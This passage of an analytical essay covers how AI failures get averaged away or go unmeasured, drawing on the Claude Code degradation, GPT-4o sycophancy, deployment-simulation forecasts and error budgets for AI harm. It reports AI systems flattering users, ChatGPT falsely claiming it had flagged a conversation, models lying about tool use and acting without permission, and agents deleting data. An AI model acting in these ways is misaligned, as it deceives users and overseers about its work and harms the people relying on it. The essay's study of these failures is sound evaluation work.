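The complaints were confusing because the problems started and ended on different dates. Until March 26, only the lower effort setting was active. For the next 12 days, a user could have that problem, the memory bug, both or neither, depending on their settings and whether they had taken a long break. From April 7 only the bug remained, and from April 10 to 16 none of the three changes was active. A comparison of March with April would therefore have included faults in both months. Anthropic writes that the combined effect "looked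 like broad, inconsistent degradation".

Anthropic began investigating user reports in early March but at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. Fortune (2026) reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions in the meantime and that users felt "gaslit" by the company's response. Anthropic later said that users had made the fixes possible by sending reports from within the program and posting specific, reproducible examples online. Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of a software consultancy, pointed out to LeadDev that Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks after the first problem had shipped.

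Programmers are unusually good at reporting such faults because they can run the code and see it fail. But even they may notice a fault late if nobody is watching the agent work. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that in automated pipelines a drop in quality can go unnoticed "until 3 tasks downstream".

A similar fault could affect safety. An agent might decide not to delete a folder because another program needs it, then lose that reasoning and delete the folder later. Tests that always start a new session would never reveal this fault, and if few sessions resumed after a break, the overall rate of harmful actions would barely change. Fortune also reports that cybersecurity professionals had warned of potentially dangerous code during the Claude Code episode, though these warnings do not measure harm.

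In response, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the exact version that customers have, and that it would run a broad set of tests for each model on every change to Claude Code's system prompt. For any change that might make Claude less capable, it promised soak periods, more evaluations and gradual rollouts.

### Averaged away or never measured

A finer breakdown can recover a signal that an average absorbed, but a behaviour that no measure recorded as bad requires a new test.

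OpenAI's tests mostly didn't measure GPT-4o's sycophancy. Dividing the A/B results by country, topic and day would still have shown only whether users were satisfied. It might have revealed a group that disliked the flattery, but not the people who were harmed by answers they enjoyed. The testers' unease did point to the problem. Averaging didn't hide that unease, because OpenAI considered it separately and chose to override it.

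The Claude Code case had elements of both. Anthropic's first tests did not reproduce the memory bug, but users were complaining about its effects, and their complaints were mixed with ordinary ones and with others about the effort setting. Sorting the complaints by whether the user had resumed an old session might have revealed the pattern sooner. Anthropic did not measure the effect of the writing instruction until it ran the broader tests. The effort setting fits neither explanation well, because Anthropic measured a small loss and accepted it. The average over tasks may have hidden a larger loss on difficult work, which would explain why users minded more than the tests suggested, but Anthropic published no breakdown that would settle this.

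Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, further divides unmeasured failures. Blindness is "incidental" if a suitable measure exists, or could be built from the available signals, but nobody has used it. It is "structural" if none of those signals could reveal the failure. The difference matters when judging a company because incidental blindness is much easier to prevent.

Bajaj cites a study by Pandey in which a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five successive test periods while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Measuring diversity revealed this drop, which would not have shown up in an hourly plot of accuracy. Of 36 real incidents that Bajaj collected from public sources, 53% were silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share is probably higher, because incidents that nobody noticed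 can't appear in such a collection.

### What outsiders found in the logs

By that definition, OpenAI's blindness to sycophancy looks incidental. In October 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, showed that OpenAI already had tools for detecting excessive agreement. He studied Allan Brooks's full conversations with ChatGPT, which Brooks said had left him shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed mental disorder.

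Adler ran the conversations through classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI had developed with MIT and released publicly earlier that year. Futurism reports that the classifiers flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks for "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% for affirming his uniqueness. It adds that OpenAI either was not using the classifiers on its service or had not said that it was.

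Those percentages come from one person's conversations, which Adler chose because they had gone badly. Without the same measurement for ordinary users, we can't tell how unusual Brooks's experience was, and the classifiers may count some harmless agreement. But the results do show that automatic measurement was feasible. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT also repeatedly told Brooks, falsely, that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. Reading the transcript revealed this, but a sycophancy score would not have.

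Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, carried out the main outside audit of Claude Code. She analysed 6,852 session files containing 17,871 blocks of reasoning and 234,760 tool calls, the steps in which Claude reads a file, edits it or runs a command. Her results suggested that Claude had moved from researching a problem before editing to editing first, and was reasoning less deeply. InfoQ judges that these symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit.

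The evidence on reasoning is weaker than the evidence on tool calls. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that a separate change had hidden Claude's reasoning from the screen without affecting how much the model thought. If the saved files also contained less of the reasoning, an audit of those files could mistake the change for a decline in reasoning. But hiding the text would not by itself make Claude edit a file before reading it.

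Laurenzo's audit followed the same kind of work over time, whereas a company-wide average combines many kinds. It also described how Claude's behaviour had changed, which a drop in satisfaction would not have shown. Like Adler, she examined cases that had already raised concern, so neither audit shows how common the problem was among all users.

### Since April 2026

Public information about later faults often has too little detail for comparison. On October 27, 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) listed three affected services for developers. Eight minutes after it appeared, the notice gave no cause and did not state whether the model's answers had become slower, worse or both.

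A better test of what OpenAI had learned came the previous month, when it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had become worse in two areas. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the model was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was also less prone to laziness, so a score that combined all three behaviors could have stayed level or risen.

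In early 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests more to track progress than to stop a release. By September 2026, its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use. The cancelled release suggests that the promise to let behavioural problems block a launch had some effect. But deception and acting without permission were already familiar concerns, so the cancellation doesn't show that the new tests would catch a problem nobody had thought to measure.

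Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The GPT-4o release gives the objection some support. OpenAI had a warning before that launch too, and it was free to decide that users' ratings mattered more.

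## How finely results can be broken down

If a company responded to the failures described so far by publishing a separate rate for every language, task and day, most of those rates would rest on very few cases. Many would look alarming or reassuring by chance, and some would reveal something about a particular person.

### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a company checks 300 conversations in one slice and finds no failures. The true failure rate, p, may still be above zero. As in the calculation of repeated exposure, the chance of finding no failures in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. By the usual convention, the result rules out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The limit is therefore where

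(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if a system has no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one.

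Each slice needs its own 30,000 conversations, so 100 slices need three million. A slice with 500 conversations a month would take five years to reach 30,000, and the company would have replaced the model long before then.

High failure rates are much easier to detect than low ones. If 20% of conversations in a slice go badly, checking 14 at random gives a 96% chance of seeing at least one bad one. A small sample can therefore reveal that a slice is badly broken, though it is only weak evidence that a slice is safe.

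Small slices also produce misleading trends, because their failure counts vary by chance even when the failure rate is steady. A slice with 1,000 conversations a week and a failure rate of 0.1% averages one bad conversation a week, but about 37% of weeks have none and about 8% have three or more.

### Average incident durations

Companies that run online services often track the mean time to recovery, the average time to fix an incident. Even a company with millions of users may have only a few dozen incidents a year, and some last far longer than the rest. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) contrasts durations that cluster around a mean of 15 minutes with durations that are most often one minute but have a long tail. In the second case, one long incident can determine the average. Nash's *Rethinking Reliability* (2022) mentions a 116-hour incident at the video company Wistia in which staff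 were updating some logs. Adding it to 19 one-hour incidents would raise the mean from one hour to 6.75 hours.

Davidovič (2021), in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, tested whether such an average can reveal a real improvement. For each of three companies, he repeatedly split past incidents into two groups, shortened the incidents in one group, and compared the means. The group with shortened incidents still had the worse mean in 38% of simulations for the first company, 40% for the second and 20% for the third, according to results quoted in *What Are MTTx Metrics Good For?*, a post by Blameless, which sells incident software. The third company had the most incidents, 2,186 compared with 798 and 350, according to Nash's (2022) slides, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*. Davidovič concludes that these averages are poorly suited to making decisions or analysing trends.

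Courtney Nash, who runs a database of public incident reports, repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. The mean seemed to rise about a third of the time. In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash describes a later version that shortened every incident by 10%. Only a company with thousands of incidents came close to a usable result. Nash also found almost no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity. A company with ten safety incidents a year therefore can't use their average length to show that it is getting better at handling them.

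A share is less sensitive to extreme cases than a mean. GitLab's *Incident Metrics* sets a target of under 30 minutes for the mean and a second target of bringing more than 80% of severe incidents under control within 30 minutes. A 116-hour incident and a 31-minute incident each count as one miss in that share. GitLab separately tracks incidents that last more than an hour, which shows some of the difference in length that the share hides.

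### A thousand healthy slices

Suppose a company tests 1,000 healthy slices and ten broken ones for an unusually high failure rate. A test at the 5% level flags about 5% of healthy slices, so the company gets about 50 false alarms. If the test also catches eight of the broken slices, only eight of about 58 alarms are real.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 slices, each then has a 0.005% chance of a false alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at all to 5% or less. However, the correction also makes real problems harder to detect. In a slice of 1,000 conversations with a normal failure rate of 1%, ten bad conversations are expected, and the correction raises the number needed to trigger an alarm from 16 to 25. If the failure rate doubles, the chance of detecting the change is about 85% without the correction and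 only about 15% with it.

How strict the threshold for an alarm should be depends on what happens after one. If an engineer can check an alarm in ten minutes, checking 50 false alarms takes about a day, which may be worthwhile to find eight broken slices. Announcing that a product is unsafe for speakers of a particular language requires stronger evidence.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI had to deal with both rare events and multiple comparisons in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They wanted to know whether GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, had developed any new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT. They sampled about 700,000 answers and assumed that their automated audit would notice any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a 5% chance of missing at least one, or 0.5% for each. To keep the chance of a miss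 that low, a kind of misbehaviour has to be common enough to appear about 20 times per sample on average, or about once in 35,000 answers.

The audit found nothing new above that threshold. The rule of three would have given a limit of about 1 in 233,000 for a single kind of failure, if the audit never missed a case. The stricter assumptions used here make the limit almost seven times higher, and even they may be too generous, because the main evidence that the audit can detect new misbehaviour is one earlier, fairly common example that it would have caught.

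### When most alarms are false

If 0.01% of conversations are bad, a million conversations include 100 bad ones. Suppose an automatic detector catches 99% of the bad conversations (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). It then flags 99 bad conversations and 9,999 harmless ones. Only about 1% of the flagged conversations are bad, and the share of all conversations flagged is about 100 times the true rate.

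In a footnote to its estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of distress, OpenAI describes a trade-off between precision, the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe conversations that its system detects. It has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. It compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

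One can correct for known errors. Let q be the share of conversations flagged, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate, which is 100% minus the specificity. Then q = sp + f(1 − p), and so

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this formula gives the true value of 0.01%. But if the company believes f is 0.99% when it is really 1%, an error of only 0.01 percentage points, the formula gives 0.02%, twice the true value.

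Breakdowns make this worse when false alarms are more common in some slices than others. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations in one language and 1% elsewhere, the model will appear about twice as dangerous in that language even if it is equally safe in all of them.

The best detectors have a specificity well above 99%. Williams and colleagues used a reasoning model to grade GPT-5.4's answers, and it flagged 3.7 per 100,000 for self-harm. Since that figure includes any false alarms, the grader's specificity must have been at least about 99.996%. But even two false alarms per 100,000 answers would mean that more than half of its flags were wrong.

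Reviewers can estimate precision by checking a sample of the flagged conversations. Estimating how many bad conversations the detector missed takes much more work. In the example, the detector misses one of the 100 bad conversations, and a reviewer would have to read about half a million unflagged conversations on average to find it.

### One person in a cell

An employer might receive weekly counts of staff whose chatbot conversations showed signs of suicidal thinking. If a team has four users and the table shows four flagged, anyone who sees it knows that all four were flagged. Counts for larger groups can also identify individuals. If a department has 41 users and two are flagged, but a separate table for the 40 who work full-time shows only one, a reader can work out that the one part-time employee was flagged.

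To protect privacy, publishers usually hide any cell with fewer than, say, ten people. They must often hide a second cell as well, or readers could work out the first from the total. Another method is to add a small random error to each count. An error of five hardly matters in a count of 5,000 but makes a count of three useless. Both methods leave the public without usable figures for the smallest groups, whose failures are the easiest to miss in an average.

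Privacy limits what a company can measure internally, though less than it limits what the company can publish. Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and, for their ChatGPT forecasts, used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats and business accounts, so their rates can't show a failure that affects only business customers, or only people who use temporary chats for sensitive subjects.

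### Choosing slices and sampling more of them

Checking every slice is impractical, so a company can choose a few where failure would do the most harm, such as drug doses or conversations about suicide in less common languages. With ten slices instead of 1,000, the Bonferroni correction sets the significance level for each test at 0.5% instead of 0.005%. The company has to choose the slices before it sees the results, because picking the ten worst-looking ones afterwards is the same as testing all 1,000. The main drawback is that the company will miss failures in slices nobody thought of.

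A random sample may contain too few conversations from the slice a company wants to measure. A slice with 0.5% of the traffic contributes only about 500 conversations to a random sample of 100,000. The company could instead take 30,000 conversations from the slice and 70,000 from the rest, then weight the two failure rates by their true shares of traffic, 0.5% and 99.5%. If the failure rate is 20% in the slice and 0.05% elsewhere, the overall rate is about 0.15%. Without the weights, the result would be about 6%. Taking more conversations from the slice leaves fewer for the rest of the traffic, so the margin of error there grows by about 19%. This method also works only if the company can identify conversations in the slice before grading them, and a rare slice may not contain 30,000.

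### Borrowing information from other slices

Partial pooling combines a slice's own result with the results of the others. Bi and colleagues describe it as a compromise between treating all groups as identical and estimating each one separately. A simple version adds k imaginary conversations with the average failure rate m to each slice. If a slice has n real conversations and x bad ones, its estimate is

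(x + km) / (n + k)

The value of k normally comes from the data, and is large when slices differ little from one another. If m = 0.1% and k = 2,000, a slice with one bad conversation in 100 has a raw rate of 1% but an estimate of only 0.14%, because one case is weak evidence. For a slice with 500 bad conversations in 50,000, the raw rate is the same, but the estimate falls only to 0.97%.

This makes the estimates for small slices much steadier, but it can hide a partial failure. If 20 of 100 conversations in a slice go badly, the formula gives about 1%, although chance could not plausibly produce 20 failures at the average rate. Bi and colleagues warn that choosing the amount of pooling by average accuracy can hide errors for a small subgroup. More flexible models allow for a few extreme slices, and a company can also show the raw counts next to the pooled estimates.

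### Watching a slice over time

If a company tests one healthy slice at the 5% level every day for 30 days, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. Sequential monitoring avoids this by accumulating evidence across days. Suppose a slice normally has two bad conversations a day, and the company wants to detect a doubling. A single day with four or more doesn't prove the rate has doubled, because a healthy slice has such a day about once a week. The company instead keeps a running total, adding each day's count minus three and resetting the total to zero whenever it goes negative. While the slice is healthy, the total tends to drift back to zero. If the daily average rises to four, the total grows by about one a day, and an alarm set at ten goes off after roughly ten days.

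Monitoring detects a failure only after a delay. A lower alarm threshold shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Monitoring also can't repair bad data. Surfing Complexity's *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) applied a control chart, which shows whether a process has moved outside its usual range, to the durations of Cloudflare's incidents. The author expected the results to be extremely unreliable because he didn't know how the time Cloudflare marked an incident as resolved related to the time customers stopped having trouble.

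### Letting software find the slices

Software can search for slices that nobody chose in advance, as in the X-ray study that grouped scans by how the model represented them. But a search over many slices can turn up high failure rates by chance. Suppose there are 1,000 slices of 1,000 conversations each, all with a true failure rate of 1%. The worst slice will typically show a rate of about 2.1%, which would count as strong evidence of a real difference in a test that doesn't correct for the number of slices searched. In a fresh sample, that slice's rate would be about 1%.

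Checking the result on separate data requires splitting the sample. Bi and colleagues point out that rare groups may then be missing from one half, and that someone has to work out which new cases belong to a group found in the old ones. Another solution is to create artificial data without any real groups, run the whole search on it, and see how large the chance differences are. This works only if the artificial data resemble the real data in the ways that produce false groups.

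Publishing the uncertainty takes almost no work by comparison. Two failures in 1,000 conversations and 200 in 100,000 both give a rate of 0.2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.02% to 0.7% for the smaller sample and from about 0.17% to 0.23% for the larger one. A reader who sees the intervals and sample sizes won't mistake the first rate for a precise one. The intervals account only for random sampling error, not for the detector's mistakes or changes in how people use the system.

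### Forecasting rare failures

Before a release there is no traffic to break down, so researchers have tried to forecast how often a new model will fail. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts would probably be refused on a single attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the chance of a harmful answer for every request in a small test set, then use the ten highest values to predict the chance for the riskiest request in a much larger set.

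The method assumes that if p is the chance that the riskiest request gets a harmful answer, −ln p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if p is 0.03% among 100 requests and 1.8% among 1,000, −ln p halves from about 8 to about 4. It should then halve to 2 among 10,000 requests and to 1 among 100,000, which predicts that p will be about 14% and 37%.

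Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A factor of ten is a wide margin, and another AI model had written all the requests in the same way, so the larger set was not real traffic. People who adapt their requests to get around a refusal could succeed more often than forecast.

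Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with what happened in real use. They took people's conversations with an older model, removed its last answer, and had the new model write another. They graded the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour and, after the release, graded real answers the same way. They revised the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the release, but before looking at the results.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the median error at a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For banned content such as hate speech, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them. OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of difficult prompts, got seven right. Individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were more mixed:

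| Behaviour, per 100,000 answers | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. This behavior was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. They estimate that a perfect copy of the service would have reduced the largest error to a factor of about 2.5.

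Over all 20 behaviours, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. It was closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20. Rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 behaviours, and the simulation was closer for eight of those. Forecasts are most useful for behaviours that change this much, but a company doesn't know in advance which ones will. Misbehaviour rates also varied within the life of a single model, often by more than they changed between one model and the next. Part of an apparent difference between two models may therefore come from the weeks in which they were measured.

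Outsiders can run a similar simulation without private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, and the simulation picked the better of two models 64% of the time.

OpenAI says that its method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a failure that rare could still happen 5,000 times daily. The lowest measurable rate is much higher for a subset of the traffic, such as a single language. A language with 0.5% of the traffic would contribute about 3,500 answers to a sample of 700,000. Even if none of those answers were bad, the true rate in that language could be as high as 86 per 100,000, more than twice the rate of calculator hacking in the whole sample. Williams and colleagues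 suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for it afterwards, which might detect failures as rare as one in ten million conversations. That would not help with failures that appear only when a new model can do things that nobody asked the old one to do.

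## Error budgets and whether harm can have one

A company that can measure its failure rate still has to decide how much failure to accept. Site reliability engineers call this accepted amount an error budget. If their service level objective (SLO) is that 99.9% of requests succeed, the budget is the other 0.1%.

The error budget is meant to settle an old dispute between developers, who want to release new features quickly, and the people who keep the service running, who know that most outages follow a change. Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of its reliability handbook, describes the extreme positions as launching anything at any time and never changing a system that works. According to Google's *Embracing Risk*, teams usually reach an informal balance but can rarely show that it reflects more than the engineers' negotiating skill.

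With an error budget, product managers set a reliability target for the quarter and the monitoring system measures the result. Developers can release new versions as long as some budget remains. When it is nearly gone, they have their own reason to test more, because exceeding it would stop their launches. This depends on the reliability team having the authority to stop a launch.

Google sets its reliability targets below 100% because one more step in reliability can cost 100 times as much as the step before, and someone whose phone works 99% of the time can't tell a 99.99% service from a 99.999% one. It wants to beat its target, but not by much, because a large unused error budget means missed chances to add features or cut costs.

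### Burn rates and freezes

Ross, Brown and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Available . . . or not?* that a 99.9% target allows a complete outage for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. For a service measured by requests, the same target allows 10,000 failures in 10 million requests.

The burn rate is the observed error rate divided by the error rate the SLO permits. With a 99.9% target, a steady error rate of 0.1% is a burn rate of 1 and uses up the budget in 30 days. An error rate of 1% is a burn rate of 10 and uses it up in three days. A total outage is a burn rate of 1,000 and uses it up in 43 minutes.

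Google's *Alerting on SLOs* recommends these alarms as a starting point:

| Measured over | Burn rate that triggers the alarm | Share of the 30-day budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 2% | Page an engineer |
| 6 hours | 6 | 5% | Page an engineer |
| 3 days | 1 | 10% | Open a ticket for a working day |

The third column is the burn rate multiplied by the fraction of the 30 days covered by the alarm's window. One hour is 1/720 of 30 days, so a burn rate of 14.4 gives 14.4/720, or 2%.

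Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) covers a fictional mobile game. If the game exceeds its error budget for the preceding four weeks, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs. The freeze lasts until the service meets its target again. Thurgood describes it as permission to concentrate on reliability, not as a punishment. Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, so a freeze should reduce failures.

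### A slice that always fails

Suppose every request in a slice with 0.05% of the traffic fails and all other requests succeed. In a month with 10 million requests, that is 5,000 failures. The overall error rate is 0.05%, half of what a 99.9% target permits, so the burn rate is 0.5. No alarm in the table goes off at that rate, and half the budget is unused at the end of each month, so the slice can fail for years without triggering a freeze.

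Thurgood's policy requires a postmortem for any single incident that uses more than 20% of the budget. This one uses 50%, so the rule might catch it, but only if someone recognises the 5,000 failures as one incident, and the burn rate doesn't group them. A slice with 0.01% of the traffic would use only 10% of the budget, so it wouldn't trigger this rule either.

According to Google's chapter on alarms, engineers often combine small services to reduce false alarms, and one of them can then fail completely without counting as a significant event. The chapter suggests that alarms covering longer periods will eventually catch such failures. With a 99.9% target and the alarms in the table, that works only if the failing service has at least about 0.1% of the group's traffic, or if other failures raise the group's error rate to about that level.

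### What engineers disagree about

Even engineers who like error budgets differ on how strictly to enforce them. Google Cloud (2018) calls a freeze a drastic last resort and suggests that teams first agree to move some time from features to reliability. Stephen Thorne of Google warned other organisations against copying Google's targets and said hard punishments could be counterproductive (InfoQ, 2018). SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* also warns against blind copying. A guest on a Google podcast said some of the biggest failures occur at companies that impose SLOs by decree and leave engineers no time to work out what to measure.

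Surfing Complexity's *Error budgets and the legacy of Herbert Heinrich* (2021) makes the more basic objection that error budgets don't reduce the risk of large incidents. Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, studied thousands of workplace accidents and reported in 1931 that there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury for every major injury. If that ratio were fixed, preventing small accidents would also prevent large ones. Error budgets rely on a similar idea, because they mostly record small failures. Near misses don't use any budget, and a major incident uses it only after it has happened.

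Later evidence contradicts the fixed ratio. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone six years without an injury before it exploded in 2010. One study found that airlines with more non-fatal incidents had a lower risk of passenger deaths. Another found that British construction companies with a zero-accident policy had more major injuries and deaths than companies without one.

These correlations have other possible explanations. Airlines that record more incidents may be more careful, and construction companies may adopt a zero-accident policy because their work is dangerous. A freeze may also prevent some large outages, since changes can cause those too. But the evidence is strong enough that nobody should assume fewer small failures mean a lower risk of large ones. For an AI company, fewer wrong citations would be poor evidence that its agents have become less likely to delete a customer's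 data.

Google has partly moved towards this view. *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) says that error budgets suited simple web services, but that some losses in today's products, such as privacy breaches and lost data, must never occur. It calls these "error budgets of zero".

### The case for a budget for AI harm

A company could still try to apply error budgets to AI misbehaviour. Before a release, it would decide that at most, say, 0.01% of conversations may contain a seriously harmful answer, and stop releasing new versions if it exceeded that limit.

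An error budget for harm has advantages. If OpenAI had agreed on a limit for sycophancy in advance, that limit would have been harder to dismiss than its testers' unease about GPT-4o. A budget also allows for occasional failures, which any useful model will have. If the target is zero, everyone knows the company will miss it, and staff have no guidance on how bad a month has to be before they act. And because a model can avoid harmful answers by refusing to discuss medicine at all, tolerating some failures can let it be useful.

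The case for an error budget rests on five assumptions that come from web services: failures can't be eliminated entirely, they are interchangeable, people can recover from them, the company sees them promptly, and whoever spends the budget answers to the people affected. How well these assumptions hold varies greatly between a chatbot that cites a paper that doesn't exist, an agent that deletes a company's database, and a chatbot that encourages someone to harm themselves.

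### When zero is possible

The usual reason for tolerating some failures in a service doesn't extend to harm. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* calls 100% "the wrong reliability target for basically everything" but makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes. The usual reason is that people don't notice very rare failures among all the others. Google measured typical error rates of 0.01% to 1% for internet providers, so a website that fails less often than that is hard to distinguish from a bad connection. Encouragement to self-harm is harmful regardless of how often the person's connection fails.

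A better argument for an error budget is that removing every error is costly and difficult. This is true of citations. Software can check that a cited paper exists, but it can't always check that the paper supports the claim, so some errors will remain.

In the database example, the error budget depends on whether the company counts attempted deletions or permanent losses. Nobody can promise that an agent will never try to delete a database. But the customer can withhold permission to delete, require a person's approval, or keep a backup that the agent can't reach. These measures can bring the rate of permanent loss very close to zero, even though the agent's failure rate stays above zero.

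No comparable lock exists for encouragement of self-harm, because the text does the damage. A filter can block many such answers, but it will miss some and will block conversations that might have helped. A chatbot that refused to discuss suicide at all would abandon people in a crisis and could still miss someone who only hinted at it. Zero failures is probably unattainable, but that alone doesn't make any particular number acceptable.

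### Trading one failure for another

A single error budget counts all failures equally. Suppose it allows 1,000 bad conversations in a million. A month with 1,000 invented citations uses as much of the budget as a month with 900 invented citations and 100 conversations that encouraged self-harm. If a team eliminates 500 citation errors, the system can have 500 more failures of any other kind without using more of the budget.

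Google doesn't apply its own method this mechanically. *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an app that stores people's contacts. If profile pictures sometimes don't load, engineers should fix the fault quickly. If the app shows one user's private contacts to another, taking the whole service down during the repair would be appropriate, even though the outage causes far more failed requests than the fault did.

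A company could weight failures differently, so that one deleted database counts as much as 1,000 wrong citations. This would make the total more sensible, but the company could still offset a deletion by improving its citations, even though better citations don't help the customer who lost the database.

### Recovery and detection

A failed web request usually does little harm because the user tries again. The error budget also recovers with time. In a scenario from Google Cloud, half the service is down for an hour and nobody can find the cause. If a week of investigation doesn't help, engineers pause new features until the outage is more than 30 days old and no longer counts against the budget.

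A wrong citation often fits this pattern if someone catches it before relying on it. A deleted database fits if there is a recent backup, since the customer may then lose only some hours of work. Without a backup, the loss is permanent. Someone whom a chatbot encourages to self-harm may be injured for life or die, and a month of good conversations with other people does not undo that.

Budgets also require a company to count failures quickly. An alarm that takes a week to register a failure is too slow if an outage can use up the budget in 43 minutes. Companies get this wrong even with ordinary services. Ross and colleagues describe a fictional website for searching Shakespeare's works, where a typo in a settings file stops every search from returning results. The dashboard shows 99.7% availability because nearly all of the few requests that still reach the web server get a success code.

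The customer's staff will probably notice a missing database as soon as their software needs it. An invented citation can sit in a report for a year until a reader looks it up. A person in a crisis may never report the chatbot's answer, and may not regard it as a failure. If the company typically learns of such cases after 60 days but its budget covers only the past four weeks, most of them will surface too late to be counted, and the current budget will look healthy however often the model fails in these ways.

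Thurgood's policy partly allows for late discoveries. The team has to work on reliability if the service would have missed its target had errors been classified correctly. An AI company could also revise its figures for past periods when it discovers new cases. This would make the record more accurate, but the harm would already have happened.

### Who spends and who pays

In the Shakespeare example, the boss wants $25 million a year in revenue. When engineers test the site as a user would, they find that 20% of searches fail or take too long. At one cent per successful search, the site would still earn $25.23 million a year, which meets the boss's goal. Ross and colleagues call the failure rate "pretty ugly" and expect some users to leave. Even so, they describe the decision whether to fix it as a business trade-off between lost revenue, the cost of a repair and whatever else the engineers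 could build.

The rest of the system is also run inside the company. According to Google's chapter, a team that has trouble launching features may choose to loosen its target, and Thurgood refers disputes about the budget to the company's chief technology officer. This is tolerable for a search site because dissatisfied users can go elsewhere, and the company loses money when they do.

A law firm that keeps getting invented citations can cancel its subscription, and a business can negotiate compensation for lost data before it gives an agent access. These customers have some influence over the AI company. A teenager in a crisis has very little, and the teenager's family may not be customers. If the company alone sets the acceptable number of people its chatbot encourages to self-harm, the people harmed have no part in the decision. They would have a say only if someone outside the company,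 such as a regulator or a court, could set or enforce the limit.

Google's practice of treating a target as both a minimum and a maximum makes this worse. An unspent error budget gives a photo site a reason to launch features faster. Applying the same rule to self-harm would mean taking more risks with people in a crisis because fewer of them than expected had been harmed. A company can set an upper limit on harm without treating the unused part as permission to take more risks, but that isn't an error budget in Google's sense.

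### Separate budgets for each slice

The simplest fix is to give each slice its own budget. If every slice meets a 99.9% target, the whole service does too. The slice with 5,000 requests a month would have a budget of five failures, and a fault that broke every request would exhaust it within about an hour.

But ordinary errors would also set off alarms. In Google's example, a service gets ten requests an hour and has a 99.9% target. One failed request uses 13.9% of its monthly error budget and pages an engineer, even if the cause was a momentary fault that isn't worth fixing. Google suggests adding artificial requests, combining small services or lowering the target. But artificial requests that succeed can hide failures that affect real users, and combining services can again hide failures in one of them.

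A large number of budgets is also hard to manage. On the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering, Alex Bramley said that measuring tens or hundreds of functions produces information overload, and recommended grouping those with related traffic and similar request rates. For AI, grouping by rate alone could combine a language in which the model is dangerous with several in which it is fine. A company would do better to keep separate budgets for a few slices where failure would be especially serious.

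### Budgets for deciding when to act

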